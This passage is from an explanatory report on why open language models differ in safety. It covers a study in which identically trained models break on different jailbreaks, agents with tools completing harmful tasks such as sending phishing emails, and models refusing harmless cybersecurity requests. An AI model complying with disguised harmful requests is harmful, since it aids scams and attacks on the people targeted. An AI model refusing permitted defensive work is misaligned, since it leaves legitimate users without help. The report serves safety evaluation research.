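Before attributing differences between models to a developer's choices, it helps to know how much two models would differ if the developer made the same choices twice. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 data mixtures. They then safety-tuned two copies of each model, using the same training examples in a different order for each copy. The tuning was based on the recipe and safety datasets of Tülu 3.

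The researchers collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests and measured how often the model failed to refuse. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in the overall failure rate, differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the tuning examples for 19%. So about half of the variation was due to chance. These estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 12% to 70% for the share due to pretraining data.

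Chance had an even larger effect on which requests a model failed to refuse. The table compares pairs of models that all had the same safety tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly from one request to the next. The last column shows the second model's failure rate as a share of the first's, on the tenth of requests where the first model failed most often.

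| What the two models share before tuning | Correlation | Second model's failures on the first model's weakest requests |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| The same data but different runs | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% |

Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weak spots, but models from separate runs on the same data differed nearly as much as models trained on different data. This pattern held in all 25 mixtures and when the researchers switched to other publicly available safety data. When they repeated one pretraining run with the same random seed on their own hardware, the result was barely more similar to the original than an ordinary second run was. Tiny differences in how the machines carry out calculations seem to be enough to give models different weak spots.

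These models are far smaller than the ones in Arena's ranking, and shares of variation can't be converted into percentage points for other models. As a rough guide, two of Fraser and colleagues' small Llama models differed by 9 points in compliance because of the tuning seed alone. A chance difference that large could change the order of two neighbours in a ranking, but it is very unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between Inkling and MiniMax.

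Chang and colleagues' results also matter for anyone who patches a model after a test. A list of the requests that defeated one version will mostly still apply after a new round of the same tuning, but it will be less reliable after a new pretraining run, even on the same data.

### Safety data and developers' policies

The explanation with the strongest experimental support is that developers use different amounts and kinds of safety data. Leaving out the safety data made Tülu 3 much less safe, and adding new safety data made Olmo 3 7B help with far fewer harmful requests. Differences in data could easily produce a spread like Arena's, but it is a guess that they did, because we don't know what data went into Inkling, Kimi and MiniMax's model.

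Developers and their contractors believe that more safety data helps. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes extra post-training that the data company used to make Nvidia's Nemotron models safer in four areas of risk, taken from a list that Nvidia and Microsoft published in October for businesses that run open models. Nvidia came last in Gray Swan's November ranking, but this is not evidence about the extra training, because nothing shows that the model in the contest had received it.

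A developer's refusal policy is hard to separate from its training data, because a developer that wants fewer refusals will normally train on fewer of them. A high harmful compliance rate may be deliberate, as with Nous Research's Hermes 4, or the developer may have focused on other things, and the test score is the same in both cases. Yet even Nous supports the list of risks that Artificial Analysis released with its index, and Nous's own benchmark rewards refusal in three categories. This suggests that most of the disagreement is about less extreme requests.

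### Refusals learned in chat may not carry over to tools

Most of the safety data described so far pairs a written request with a written answer. A model that has learned only from such data may refuse to write a phishing email but still send one when it has a mail tool. The gap in Arena's results between 26.9% for agents that started with a tool and 2.1% for those that started with text looks like strong evidence for this.

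Part of the gap comes from how the groups are defined. An immediate refusal is text, so it falls into the second group and lowers that group's rate. The figures therefore don't show that making an agent write something first would prevent harm. A better test would be to give each model the same 735 requests with and without tools and compare the two rates.

The idea is still plausible. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety tuning mainly changes the first few words of an answer, and a reply that opens with a tool call skips the place where a phrase like "I cannot" would appear. Earlier tests of agents also support it. *SafeArena*, a test of agents that use websites, found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed many harmful tasks despite the model's extensive safety training. On the test's four-level scale, which runs from refusing immediately to completing the harmful task,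 Anthropic's Claude did substantially better than Alibaba's Qwen, which very rarely refused.

Claude's result and Inkling's 3.6% show that poor safety with tools isn't inevitable. Some developers may train on examples in which an agent should refuse, while others may rely on refusals learned in chat. This difference would explain much of the spread in Arena's ranking, but nobody has shown it for these models.

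### Model size and openness about training

Size explains little of the spread. Developers usually give the names "Small" and "Flash" to their smaller or faster models, and models with these names came first and last in Arena's ranking. Earlier comparisons were also mixed. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model needed the highest share of safety data, but the largest wasn't always the safest. Size probably affects how easily a model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but this helps only if the developer makes use of it.

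Being open about training doesn't make a model safe. In Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual test, Ai2's fully documented Olmo 3.1 32B helped with far more of the translated harmful requests than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, whose training data isn't public.

Openness matters because it lets outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Full disclosure is possible, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium, evidently the one behind Apertus, for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. But outsiders can only measure how often most leading open models refuse. They can't trace the result to a training stage as they can with Olmo 3. The explanations above will remain partly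 guesswork until more developers publish their safety data, or at least say how much they used and at which stage.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

Many of the strongest open models come from China, and their safety has become a political issue. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. People who worry about these models can point to MiniMax's 44.2% in Arena's test, DeepSeek R1's weakness against jailbreaks and Qwen's record in *SafeArena*.

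Other results suggest that nationality is a poor guide. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate of the 15 models in Arena's test, 5 points above the American company in first place and 36 points below MiniMax, which is Chinese like Moonshot. Excluding Chinese models would rule out the second-best model in Arena's ranking as well as the worst. Qwen3.5-27B was among the safest models in Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison, and the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest was American.

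Permissive models are also arguably useful, particularly in cybersecurity. Someone defending a network may need to take malicious code apart or reproduce an attack on their own system, and a strict model may refuse because the request looks the same as an attacker's. Apertus 1.5 refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in CyberSecEval. Open models suit defensive work because defenders can run them without sending sensitive data to another company.

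This argument doesn't justify most of the compliance that Arena found. The models complied more often with requests for scams than for cyberattacks, and defenders probably don't need an agent to carry out a scam. A model can also help defenders without complying with most harmful requests. Llama 3.1, for example, refused none of those harmless cybersecurity requests and helped with very few of the harmful requests in the Aya set.

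Scale AI illustrates how fine the distinction can be with the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open model on a network with no outside connection. One request is for a summary of public reports about an accident at a chemical plant. The next, presented as a training exercise, is for instructions on how to cause one. The model needs to answer the first to be useful to the analyst and refuse the second to be safe. Unless the agency has installed its own filter, only the model's tuning can make it treat the two requests differently.
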